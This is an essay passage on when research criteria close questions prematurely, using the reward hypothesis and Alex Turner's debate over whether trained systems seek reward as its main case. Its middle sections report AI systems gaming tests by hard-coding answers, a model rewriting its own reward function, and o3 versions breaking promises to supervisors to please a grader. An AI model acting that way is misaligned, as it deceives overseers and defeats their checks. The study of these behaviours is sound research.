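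- *Transitivity:* if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence:* someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that satisfy these conditions have a utility function, u, and the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average utility. The fifth condition is new and concerns time. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history A with that step added at the front. Adding the step may shrink the difference in utility between two histories, but only by a factor that depends on the step:

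u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1

Now let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the usual reinforcement learning formula, in which the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that the formula can represent preferences if and only if they satisfy all five conditions. The reward is then "Markov", meaning it depends only on the latest step.

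A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had proved a similar theorem in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Their extra condition is that the past should not affect how one ranks possible futures. In their version the factor can be any positive number, so a step can also increase the importance of what follows.

### Pressing a button exactly once

Suppose the goal is to press a button exactly once, and the program's observations are the same whether or not it has already pressed. Let t be one press. A history with no presses has utility 0, one press has utility r, and two presses have utility r + γr. One press is better than none, so r > 0. Two presses are as bad as none, so r + γr = 0 and γ must be −1, which neither theorem allows.

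Ranking two presses slightly above none would not help, because the discount γ has to be negative whenever a second press makes things worse. A discount can make the future matter less after a press, but it cannot make a good outcome bad. "Press the button at least once" is easy by comparison, because the designers set γ to 0 for a press and nothing that happens afterwards counts.

They can express "exactly once" by adding to the observations a counter that reads 0, 1 or "more". A press earns 1 when the counter reads 0, −1 when it reads 1, and nothing after that. Without discounting, the totals for zero, one, two and three presses are 0, 1, 0 and 0, as required. Bowling and colleagues permit this sort of repair, since they let the reward depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the program observes and may include extra memory.

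The counter looks like a good patch because there is a reason for it apart from the counterexample. Anyone who wants to judge whether the program has succeeded must keep count. The counter clarifies the goal and leaves the hypothesis mostly unchanged.

Allowing designers to add any memory they like is more worrying. To reward a program step by step for never writing the same sentence twice, they need a record of every sentence it has written. If they may add any record, the fifth condition no longer rules anything out. A defender of the hypothesis can avoid this by saying in advance how much memory the observations may contain.

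### Readings on which the hypothesis cannot fail

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that the step brings about:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Adding up these rewards cancels everything except the utility of the complete history. For the button, the first press earns 1 − 0 = 1 and the second earns 0 − 1 = −1, with no need for a counter. Bowling and colleagues say the hypothesis then holds trivially. They also say that a program or observer with limited memory may be unable to calculate such a reward.

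A second trick is to derive the reward from the behaviour. Any program maximises its reward perfectly if it gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what it was going to do anyway, and so does a stone that gets 1 for every second it lies still. If rewards can be assigned this way, no behaviour could refute the hypothesis, just as nothing Sen's customer did at the bakery could refute the claim that he always does what is best for himself. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for a related reason. If the goal is simply to follow a certain policy, intelligence amounts to little more than carrying it out.

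The theorem improves on both readings because its conditions determine which preferences would be counterexamples. It also resembles what Lakatos called lemma-incorporation, because those conditions come from the steps of the proof rather than from a list of forbidden goals.

### Goals that break the other conditions

A taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average emissions within a legal limit. Driving gently earns 5 a day and emits exactly the limit. Driving fast earns 10 but emits one unit over the limit. Staying in the garage earns nothing and emits one unit under the limit. The firm prefers gentle driving to fast driving because fast driving breaks the law.

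Now suppose the taxi firm tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to drive or stay in the garage. On average it earns 2.5 a day with gentle driving and 5 with fast driving. Fast driving now puts its average emissions exactly at the limit, so it is the better choice. The independence axiom rules out this reversal. In 2020 Csaba Szepesvári raised goals of this kind as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues answer that such goals do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". That is consistent with their theorem, but the taxi firm plainly has a goal in the ordinary sense.

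Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. Suppose that a program receives 0 or 1 at random and can then take either 0 or 1 more. Its score is its average total minus three times the variance, which measures how widely the totals spread. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, with no variance and a score of 1. The best choice therefore depends on what the program has already received.

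Adding a record of the first number, which Bowling and colleagues say solves this problem, solves only part of it. With that record, designers can write a reward that ranks the best plan first. They still cannot reproduce the full ranking of plans, because rankings by average total always satisfy independence, while rankings that penalise variance do not.

Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022), in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, prove that under some appealing conditions an agent with several objectives needs a non-Markov reward, one that depends on more than the latest step. There is also no obvious replacement for Markov rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective. They find that several can each express a task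 that the others cannot, and they doubt that the most expressive ones are practical to optimise.

Abel and colleagues object mainly to completeness, because some values may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who says that a stick cannot be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs would take whichever one paid an extra pound, while someone who cannot compare them may still be undecided after one offer rises by a pound. A reward function gives every history a number, so it represents the second person as either indifferent or having a preference they lack.

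A defender of the hypothesis can point out that a program has to do something, so its choices amount to a ranking. But this does not show that the person who set the goal had such a ranking. The reply also comes close to the reading of the hypothesis that no behaviour could refute.

### Is reward enough?

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, take Silver and colleagues to mean that reward maximisation can underpin all intelligence, natural and artificial, and is a suitable basis for building general AI. They think a reward expressed as a single number is not enough. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, lists language, imitation, perception and several other activities that he thinks reward maximisation does not explain, and he thinks the idea closely resembles radical behaviourism.

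A test that both sides would accept is hard to find. Large language models learn a great deal by predicting text before any reinforcement learning begins, which seems to show that a system can acquire many abilities without reward. A defender of the claim could reply that the score for a good prediction is a reward, but the claim would then cover almost any program that learns by improving a score, and would be much less informative about reinforcement learning. A defender could instead reply that reward alone would have produced the same abilities in a rich enough environment. This reply keeps the claim's original meaning and is testable in principle, although nobody currently knows how to run the test at a reasonable cost.

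### Turner's argument

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejected the prediction that trained systems will want reward. Turner wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory and says he used to believe the prediction himself. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.

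His argument uses a robot that puts rubbish in a bin, and can be set out in four steps.

1. A trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot bins some rubbish.
2. Each press strengthens the processing that led to the action. At that point the robot is mostly processing where the rubbish is and how to pick it up, so those are the tendencies that grow.
3. Later the robot learns what the button does. It has never earned reward by seeking button presses, so this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button.
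4. If it has come to aim at clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

Turner argues that training can select for reward without producing an agent that wants reward, in the way that evolution selected for reproductive success but people want many other things. If a program earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as it selects for reward.

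Theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume conditions no real system meets, such as trying every action. A robot that did this would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

Other researchers replied in the comments under the essay. Paul Christiano thought that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training will favour it. Lukas Finnveden gave the most persuasive example. If people rate a system's answers, it can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the raters will like. Steve Byrnes replied that training also favours some policies for reasons other than reward, such as a penalty on complexity,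 so a small advantage in reward may not determine which policy training produces. Jacob Cannell argued that a system able to predict how training will change it can also predict future reward, and will plan to get it.

Turner's argument is strong if reward and task completion nearly always coincide and the system knows little about how people train it. Finnveden's is strong if raters often make mistakes that the system can predict, which fairly describes how developers train many language models.

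Turner has revised his position several times. In November 2022 he corrected his account of what reward strengthens, which did not hold for all algorithms. In September 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the consequences of actions, although the original had suggested that the main lessons applied more widely. This restriction excludes the kind of planning system Cannell had in mind, but the reason for it is in the argument itself, since step 2 describes what these methods do.

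Turner later withdrew another argument. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system started seeking it early in training, when it would not yet have a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce it.

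Philosophers are also still working on the question. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, starts from the expectation that reward should be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the agent is trying to get. He proposes that in humans and other animals the signal is only evidence about a hidden quantity that the mind pursues, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. A rational agent of this kind would not press a button to produce the signal artificially, because it would only be misleading itself. This would explain why many people regard compulsive scrolling as a mistake, but it leaves open whether current AI systems work the same way.

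### What trained systems pursue

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. In reward optimisation, it pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the software that calculates it. Turner thinks almost everything observed so far is specification gaming.

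Specification gaming is common in some settings and rare in others. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found it in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks but in over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. It also cites a benchmark of 13 models on which the newest Claude models never exploited a loophole and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9 per cent of the time. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut the exploits by 87.7 per cent. These figures do not distinguish reward maximisation from a learned habit of cutting corners, since either would lead a model to exploit loopholes.

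Reward tampering is stronger evidence. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that became steadily easier to cheat at, then gave it a chance to change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the same result striking, because nobody had trained the model to tamper and further training did not eliminate the behaviour. Both readings are reasonable, since the result shows that tampering can arise from lesser cheating and that even a model trained to cheat rarely tampered. The review also warns that such a series of tasks may never occur in ordinary training.

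Turner had complained that there was no experimental evidence about reward optimisation without tampering, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) have now provided some in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points during reinforcement learning.

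The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the software that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model follows the grader, the first copy should break the promise more often than the second.

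| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On a set of 14 coding tests, the tendency to follow the grader's preferences also rose during training, while the balance between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become more suggestible. A different model, which other researchers had trained to exploit loopholes, shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

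The versions of o3 in the experiment had no safety training, so they may differ a good deal from models the public uses. The trend varied from test to test. Some models recognised that they were in a test, and one of them chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish between models that pursue the grader's approval for its own sake and models that pursue it as a means to something else. They also treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that depends on the situation.

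Turner has made two predictions that results like these could refute. The first is that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets three conditions:

- given a clear choice, it picks more reward without the task over the task without more reward, in over 70 per cent of cases and across varied tasks;
- this tendency comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it; and
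- the system tries to influence the reward signal itself.

The second prediction is that even if such a system appears, nobody will show that its behaviour came from reinforcement learning rather than from text about AI in its training data. One way to show this would be to repeat the result with a model trained without any such text.

None of these experiments refutes either prediction. The late version of o3 exceeded 70 per cent in the promise test, but it was finishing a task, not choosing reward without the task, and it did not try to alter its reward. The tampering experiment meets the third condition in a few trials and fails the first by a wide margin. The o3 results do count against a broader reading of Turner's essay, which is that reinforcement learning does not particularly tend to make systems act on their beliefs about what will earn reward.

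### The signs so far

| Claim | Patching | Redefining the target | Dismissing questions | Declining tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal can be a reward | 2019, arguable | 2023, announced | Not seen | Not seen |
| Reward is enough for intelligence | Not seen | Possible | Not seen | Not seen |
| Trained systems will want reward | Not seen | 2018, disputed | Not seen | Not seen |
| Turner's denial | 2022–23 | After 2022, arguable | 2022, in part | Not seen |

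In 2019 Silviu Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every rational preference, and recommended one that varies with the situation. This gives the model more freedom, but there was already an independent reason for variable discounts, because Martha White had developed them in 2017 to bring several kinds of learning problem under one description. Extra memory is the other addition to watch, for the reasons shown in the button example.

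Bowling and colleagues were open about their redefinition, listing the assumptions under which they treat goals as preferences. Later readers may remember that somebody settled the reward hypothesis but forget those assumptions. Software can also obscure such assumptions. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning what people want assume that a single number for each step can represent it. If someone's goal can't be represented this way, such a method will still produce numbers, and they may not show that anything is wrong.

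The textbook's statement that agents always try to increase their reward may be a case of substitution, in which a result about one concept is mistaken for a result about another. Byrnes described such statements as sloppy talk, whereas Turner thinks many experts believed them. Richard Ngo replied that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner thought. A survey in 2018 could have settled how many did, but nobody seems to have done one.

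Turner's own side shows at least as many signs. Under his 2022 definition, a system could be a reward optimiser without representing reward internally. A model that passes a faulty test instead of doing what the user asked has arguably chosen to get reward without doing the task, so it might have counted. His later predictions exclude this case by requiring the system to interfere with the reward signal. He announced this narrower target, and it fits his original examples of seizing the button, but it also removes the most common apparent counterexample. Højmark and colleagues changed the target in the opposite direction. They require a model to represent its grader but not to interfere with the reward.

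In 2022 Turner also told researchers to stop worrying about finding objectives that would be safe to maximise, because he did not expect training to produce systems that maximise them. He judged the question not worth answering on the basis of the disputed prediction, and the question still matters if Christiano was right.

Neither side has become noticeably less willing to discuss awkward results. David Abel helped prove the 2023 theorem and a year later listed the reward hypothesis among the dogmas of his field. He and his co-authors added that it is not really a dogma, since Sutton had called it a hypothesis from the start. They compare it to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that Turing's machines can compute everything a person could calculate by rule. Turner has kept dated corrections at the top and bottom of his essay. The main limitation of this evidence is that it all comes from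 published work and public comments, which leave out rejected papers and unfunded projects.

These entries test the signs before the outcome is known. Turner and the people he criticised hold nearly opposite views about what training produces, and the table shows at least one possible sign against each view. If later experiments show that either view is correct, the signs against it will have been false alarms.

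## How often the signs give false alarms, and whether they can be read without hindsight

All four signs also appear in sound work. Kripke added parameters to the models of modal logic, Carnap approved of replacing the concept of warmth with temperature, Einstein dismissed absolute simultaneity, and physicists were right not to leave Weber's reported detection of gravitational waves unexplained.

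Williamson describes another benign addition, from the study of language. Suppose someone says on Monday, "When it's tomorrow, I'll feel better." A theory of meaning needs one date for when the person speaks, which fixes "tomorrow" as Tuesday, and another for when "it's tomorrow" is true. With only one date, "it's tomorrow" would never be true, because no day is the day after itself. The philosopher David Kaplan therefore gave his models separate parameters for the situation in which someone speaks and the situation they are speaking about. Williamson counts this as progress, but he suspects that semanticists learned from successes like Kaplan's and Kripke's that progress consists in adding parameters. If so, false alarms do harm even when nobody acts on them, because people who have often been right to ignore a sign will go on ignoring it.

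Examples like these show that false alarms happen, but not how often. Psychologist Paul Meehl's *Cliometric Metatheory* makes this point with a case from chemistry. In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atoms of all elements are built from hydrogen, so their weights should be whole numbers. Chlorine's weight was 35.5, and for about half a century hardly anyone supported Prout. Chemists then learned that chlorine is a roughly three-to-one mixture of atoms weighing about 35 and 37, which averages 35.5. Paul Feyerabend liked to use the case against Lakatos's idea of a degenerating programme. Meehl answers that it refutes only the claim that nobody ever revives a theory after dropping it over a stubborn anomaly, and he knows of no one who has made that claim. Advice about when to drop a theory, like advice to buy life insurance, rests on how things usually turn out, so a single case can't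 refute it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody has measured how often the four signs appear, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 criteria, 100 close a question prematurely and 900 are sound. Each sign appears in 80 per cent of the premature criteria and 40 per cent of the sound ones. Any one sign therefore appears in 80 premature criteria and 360 sound ones, so a criterion with that sign has an 80 in 440 chance of being premature, or about 18 per cent.

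If the signs are independent, further signs raise the chance as follows.

| Signs seen | Premature closures with all of them | Sound criteria with all of them | Chance that the closure is premature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| 2 | 64 | 144 | 31% |
| 3 | 51 | 58 | 47% |
| 4 | 41 | 23 | 64% |

Even when all four signs are present, there is more than a one-in-three chance that nothing is wrong. Anyone who waits for all four will also miss 59 of the 100 premature closures.

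If an observer sees three signs and establishes that the fourth is absent, the chance of premature closure on the invented numbers falls from 47 to 23 per cent, hardly more than for a single sign. By 1946 verificationism had shown every sign except declining tolerance of anomalies. The figure for it is 23 per cent if tolerance really held up, but 47 per cent if any decline was hidden in referees' reports that nobody else could read.

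The result is also sensitive to the starting assumptions. If each sign appeared in only 10 per cent of sound criteria, one sign would raise the chance of premature closure to 47 per cent. If it appeared in 80 per cent of them, seeing it would not change the chance at all. And if 2 per cent of criteria closed prematurely, one sign at the original rates would raise the chance to only 4 per cent. Whether a sign is present in a particular field therefore usually matters less than how often it appears in sound criteria and how often criteria close prematurely.

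### Signs that come together

The signs are probably not independent. An ambitious criterion attracts critics, who produce counterexamples, and its defenders then have more occasions to patch it, redefine its target and lose patience. A modest criterion that nobody cares about may show no signs, however bad it is. One act can also count as two signs, as when Schlick decided that scientific laws were not statements, which both dealt with a counterexample and redefined the target. And once an observer who already dislikes a field has seen one sign, they may find it easy to see the others.

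Suppose that 90 per cent of the premature closures with one sign also have a second, as do 75 per cent of the sound criteria with one sign. The observer will then find both signs in 72 premature closures and 270 sound criteria, so the chance that a case with both signs is a premature closure is 21 per cent instead of 31. In the extreme case, where all four signs always appear together, the chance stays at 18 per cent, the same as with one sign.

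Dependence can also make the signs more informative. If the signs clustered only in the premature closures and stayed independent in the sound ones, 72 of the 216 closures showing both signs would be premature, or 33 per cent. But sound criteria also draw heavy criticism, so the signs seem more likely to cluster in both groups. Until somebody has counted how often they occur together in each group, a cautious observer should treat a second sign as adding only a little to the first.

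### Obvious to whom?

These calculations assume that people can tell whether a sign is present. In philosophy, the signs may have been easy to see only afterwards. Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, calls the increasingly contrived definitions of knowledge after Gettier "obvious signs of a degenerating research program". But the philosophers who wrote those definitions felt they were discovering hidden complexity. In his later chapter on overfitting, Williamson finds it striking "in retrospect" how little resistance there was. If the signs were obvious at the time, it is odd that so few philosophers objected.

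He suggests, as a partial explanation, that the philosophers saw their work as armchair analysis of concepts, sharply distinct from empirical science, so Lakatos's ideas about degenerating programmes may not have seemed to apply to them. He also suspects that epistemology attracted and rewarded people who already shared its assumptions.

Outsiders may have noticed sooner. Williamson recalls that in the second half of the twentieth century epistemology got a reputation as sterile and inward-looking, partly among other analytic philosophers who knew the work well. But he gives no names or dates, and people also complained about the field's preoccupation with scepticism. Critics could also find the field dull without knowing what was wrong with it. Nor is Williamson a neutral witness, since he was promoting a rival approach that starts from knowledge instead of trying to define it.

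There is better evidence in what an outsider could have checked around 1970 without knowing how things would end:

- *Whether anyone still had a reason to expect a definition.* Bertrand Russell had one in 1910. He thought that we can understand a proposition only if it consists entirely of things we are directly acquainted with, and he did not think we are acquainted with ordinary objects, so most of what we say had to break down into simpler parts. Later philosophers gave up his theory but kept looking for definitions.
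- *Whether ordinary people could use the definitions.* People apply the word "know" instantly, but Williamson compares applying one of the long definitions to a lawyer's work with a complicated law. A psychologist could have asked people to do both and timed them.
- *Whether the project had an answer to an old puzzle.* In 1942 C. H. Langford pointed out that if a definition is correct, it expresses the same concept as the word it defines, and so ought to be trivial. Philosophers never agreed on a reply.

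An outsider could therefore have had good reasons to be suspicious roughly thirty years before Williamson published his case for treating knowledge as basic. None of these reasons depends on counting patches.

These three facts were still chosen with hindsight, however. Someone could have drawn up an equally impressive list against modal logic in the 1950s. Quine, a very eminent critic, argued that much talk of possibility and necessity threatened to be incoherent. Williamson thinks Kripke's models showed that such talk faced no purely logical obstacle. A logician who left the subject because of Quine's warning would have missed its best decades.

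Meehl distinguishes between error as failing to reach the truth and error as acting unreasonably, which helps in judging people who ignored a warning. A man who buys life insurance and then outlives his wife and all six children has, in a sense, lost a bet with the insurance company, but he hasn't acted unreasonably. Philosophers who tried to repair the definition of knowledge in 1967 may have been unlucky in the same way. It is harder to excuse those who began another repair after 1983, when Shope's book had laid out a decade of increasingly complicated attempts.

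### A signal measured in advance

Choosing a signal that a computer can calculate from dated records can reduce hindsight. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2023) does this for 28,504 biomedical subfields containing nearly 1.9 million papers. Each subfield consists of one paper by a leading scientist and the papers that PubMed, a medical database, lists as similar to it.

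Their main signal is social diffusion, which measures how far a subfield's findings travel beyond the people who produced them. A program gives each paper a position based on its authors, so that papers by people who work together or share collaborators lie close to one another. The researchers then average the distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that cite them. A low average means that most citations come from people close to the authors.

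The outcome Kang and colleagues measure is a collapse of attention to a subfield. For each subfield and year, they calculate the change in citations from two years earlier and adjust it for how much that subfield's citations usually vary. They count the most extreme 0.5 per cent of falls as collapses if attention keeps declining on average afterwards. By this measure, 4,480 subfields (15.7 per cent) collapsed.

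When social diffusion falls from one standard deviation above the mean to one below, roughly the difference between a widely read subfield and an insular one, the odds of a collapse rise by 74 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 111 per cent). This estimate controls for the subfield's age, size, recent citations, retractions and several other factors. The same fall in a similar measure, based on subject matter instead of authors, raises the odds by about 50 per cent. Kang and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the difference. Being useless against heart disease doesn't make a breast cancer treatment any worse, but if other groups working on breast cancer don't take it up, something may be wrong with it.

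Collapses are rare even among insular subfields, despite the 74 per cent increase in risk. Across the study's roughly 1.3 million subfield-years, about 34 subfields in 10,000 collapsed in an average year. A rough calculation from that average gives about 26 in 10,000 for widely read subfields and 45 in 10,000 for insular ones, so more than 99 per cent of insular subfields get through any given year without collapsing. The signal can help a funding agency that watches thousands of subfields, but it is little use for predicting whether a particular one will collapse.

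Kang and colleagues write that researchers can anticipate collapses years ahead, but their main estimate uses a lag of only one year. For a collapse in 2003, they compare citations in 2003 with those in 2001, and they measure diffusion from papers published in 2001 and 2002. Some of the fall may already have happened by then. The one-year lag is also much shorter than the decades of warning that some signs gave for verificationism and behaviourism, though those dates are much less exact.

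More importantly, a true result may lose citations because everyone has learned it from textbooks, while false results may keep theirs for years. In the study's leading example, a group at Harvard claimed that stem cells could repair heart muscle. Other laboratories could not repeat the work, journals retracted more than 30 papers, and the collapse also hurt researchers who had studied heart regeneration more carefully. Kang and colleagues also warn that risky projects may need small, close-knit groups to get started, so low diffusion early on can be a false alarm.

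Premature closure may not look like a collapse. Behaviourism spread into teaching and animal training, and Hempel carried verificationism into psychology, so a measure of diffusion might well have rated both as healthy. Limited diffusion fits the definitions of knowledge better, because "inward-looking" is close to what Kang and colleagues measure. Kripke's models, by contrast, soon reached computer science, economics and linguistics. Someone could check this by counting how many of the citations to papers that define knowledge come from outside epistemology.

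### Accepting and pursuing

A weak warning may still be useful, depending on what people do about it. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory (treating it as if it were true) from pursuing it (working on it to find out what it can do). According to von Eckardt's *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than its rivals, where progress means that its theories become better at solving problems.

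Suppose an old tradition has solved 50 problems and solves one more each year, while a young one has solved 5 and solves three more each year. At these rates, the young tradition will catch up in about 23 years. Until then, a scientist can reasonably rely on the old tradition's results while working in the young one.

The same distinction applies to a criterion that shows a warning sign. With an 18 per cent chance that closure is premature, the criterion is still probably sound, so people have no good reason to stop accepting it, but they may have a good reason to pursue an alternative. Suppose a side project takes 1 unit of effort and returns 7 if the closure is premature. Its expected return is 0.7 without the sign and about 1.3 with it, so the sign makes the project worth doing. If abandoning the criterion gains 7 when the closure is premature and loses 7 when it is sound, abandoning it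 is justified only when the chance of premature closure exceeds 50 per cent. In the table, the chance is that high only when four independent signs are present.

Von Eckardt criticises Laudan's rule, focusing on the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. Premature closure creates a further difficulty, because a tradition that dismisses a question no longer has to count it as unsolved, and its record then looks better. In 1930, behaviourists could point to steady progress with rats in mazes while leaving mental images off their list of unsolved problems. Comparisons of rates of progress should therefore use a list of problems that both sides helped write.

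Not everyone in a field has to respond to a warning in the same way. Meehl hopes that most scientists will follow advice that usually works and that a few gifted ones won't. He cites Barbara McClintock, who went her own way in genetics and won a Nobel Prize. Ignoring a warning also harms some researchers more than others. In more than 80 per cent of the collapsed subfields studied by Kang and colleagues, papers still acknowledged new grants after the collapse. But researchers who published in a subfield close to its collapse published fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had published in it earlier. The two groups may have differed in other ways, since the earlier researchers had more time to establish themselves. Even so, a weak warning probably matters more to a student choosing a subject than to a professor who already has one.

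### A fair test

More histories of famous failures would not supply the missing rates. McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, explains that a detailed case study is a good way to arrive at a hypothesis but a poor way to test whether two things tend to go together, which requires a broad sample. He criticises a 1980s project at Virginia Polytechnic Institute that collected about 250 claims about how science changes and commissioned what its organisers called case studies to test 32 of them, although nearly all 32 were about quantities that tend to vary together.

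His example of a better method concerns the popular belief that young scientists accept new theories faster than old ones. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this belief on 67 British scientists who lived through the ten years after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. The scientists who had accepted evolution by 1869 were on average 39.6 years old in 1859, and the others were 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation in who accepted it, and among those who did, the older scientists accepted it as quickly as the younger ones. Anecdotes could not have shown how small the effect was.

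A similar test of the warning signs could start from an encyclopaedia published around 1950. Researchers would list every criterion it gives for what something is and draw a random sample. The sample would include sound and forgotten criteria as well as notorious ones, because the editors did not know which were which. For each criterion, the researchers would compile a file of writings from before the encyclopaedia's publication, and raters would score the four signs from that file alone. Ideally, each sign would have its own raters, so that a bad impression from one sign does not affect the scores for the others.

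Meehl recommends uncommitted raters who practise first and get corrections. They need not agree closely. If the scores of any two raters correlate at 0.60, the reliability of seven raters' average is

(7 × 0.60) / (1 + 6 × 0.60) = 0.91

on a scale where 1 is perfect. But averaging removes only the mistakes that raters make separately. If all seven know that behaviourism lost its influence, they may agree perfectly and all be wrong.

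Removing names from the files would help with obscure criteria, but any educated rater would still recognise behaviourism. The researchers could instead measure the bias by giving all the raters the same files on criteria they have never heard of, telling half of them that the field later abandoned each criterion and the other half that it survived. If the first half sees more patching, the difference is the effect of hindsight.

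A separate group that has not seen the scores would have to judge the outcomes. They would decide whether each criterion turned out to miss cases that mattered to the original inquiry, using statements of the inquiry's purpose from before 1950 so that nobody could narrow the purpose afterwards. They should also judge at more than one date, because judges in 1900 and 1910 would have given opposite verdicts on the theory of heat as the motion of molecules. The philosopher of science Peter Clark, whom McAllister quotes, concluded that the theory degenerated after 1880 and became progressive again after 1905, when it predicted the size of Brownian motion.

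*Using scientific methods to resolve questions in the history and philosophy of science* (Faust and Meehl, 1992) also calls for better ways of sampling the historical record, but a large enough sample would take a great deal of work. If 10 per cent of criteria close prematurely, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 such cases. If the sign appeared in 16 of them, the true share of premature closures that show it could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 95 per cent. Researchers would need roughly 600 criteria to estimate that share to within 10 points. Collecting equal numbers of known failures and known successes would take less work, but it would not show how common premature closure is, and the known failures are the ones whose warning signs historians have already described.
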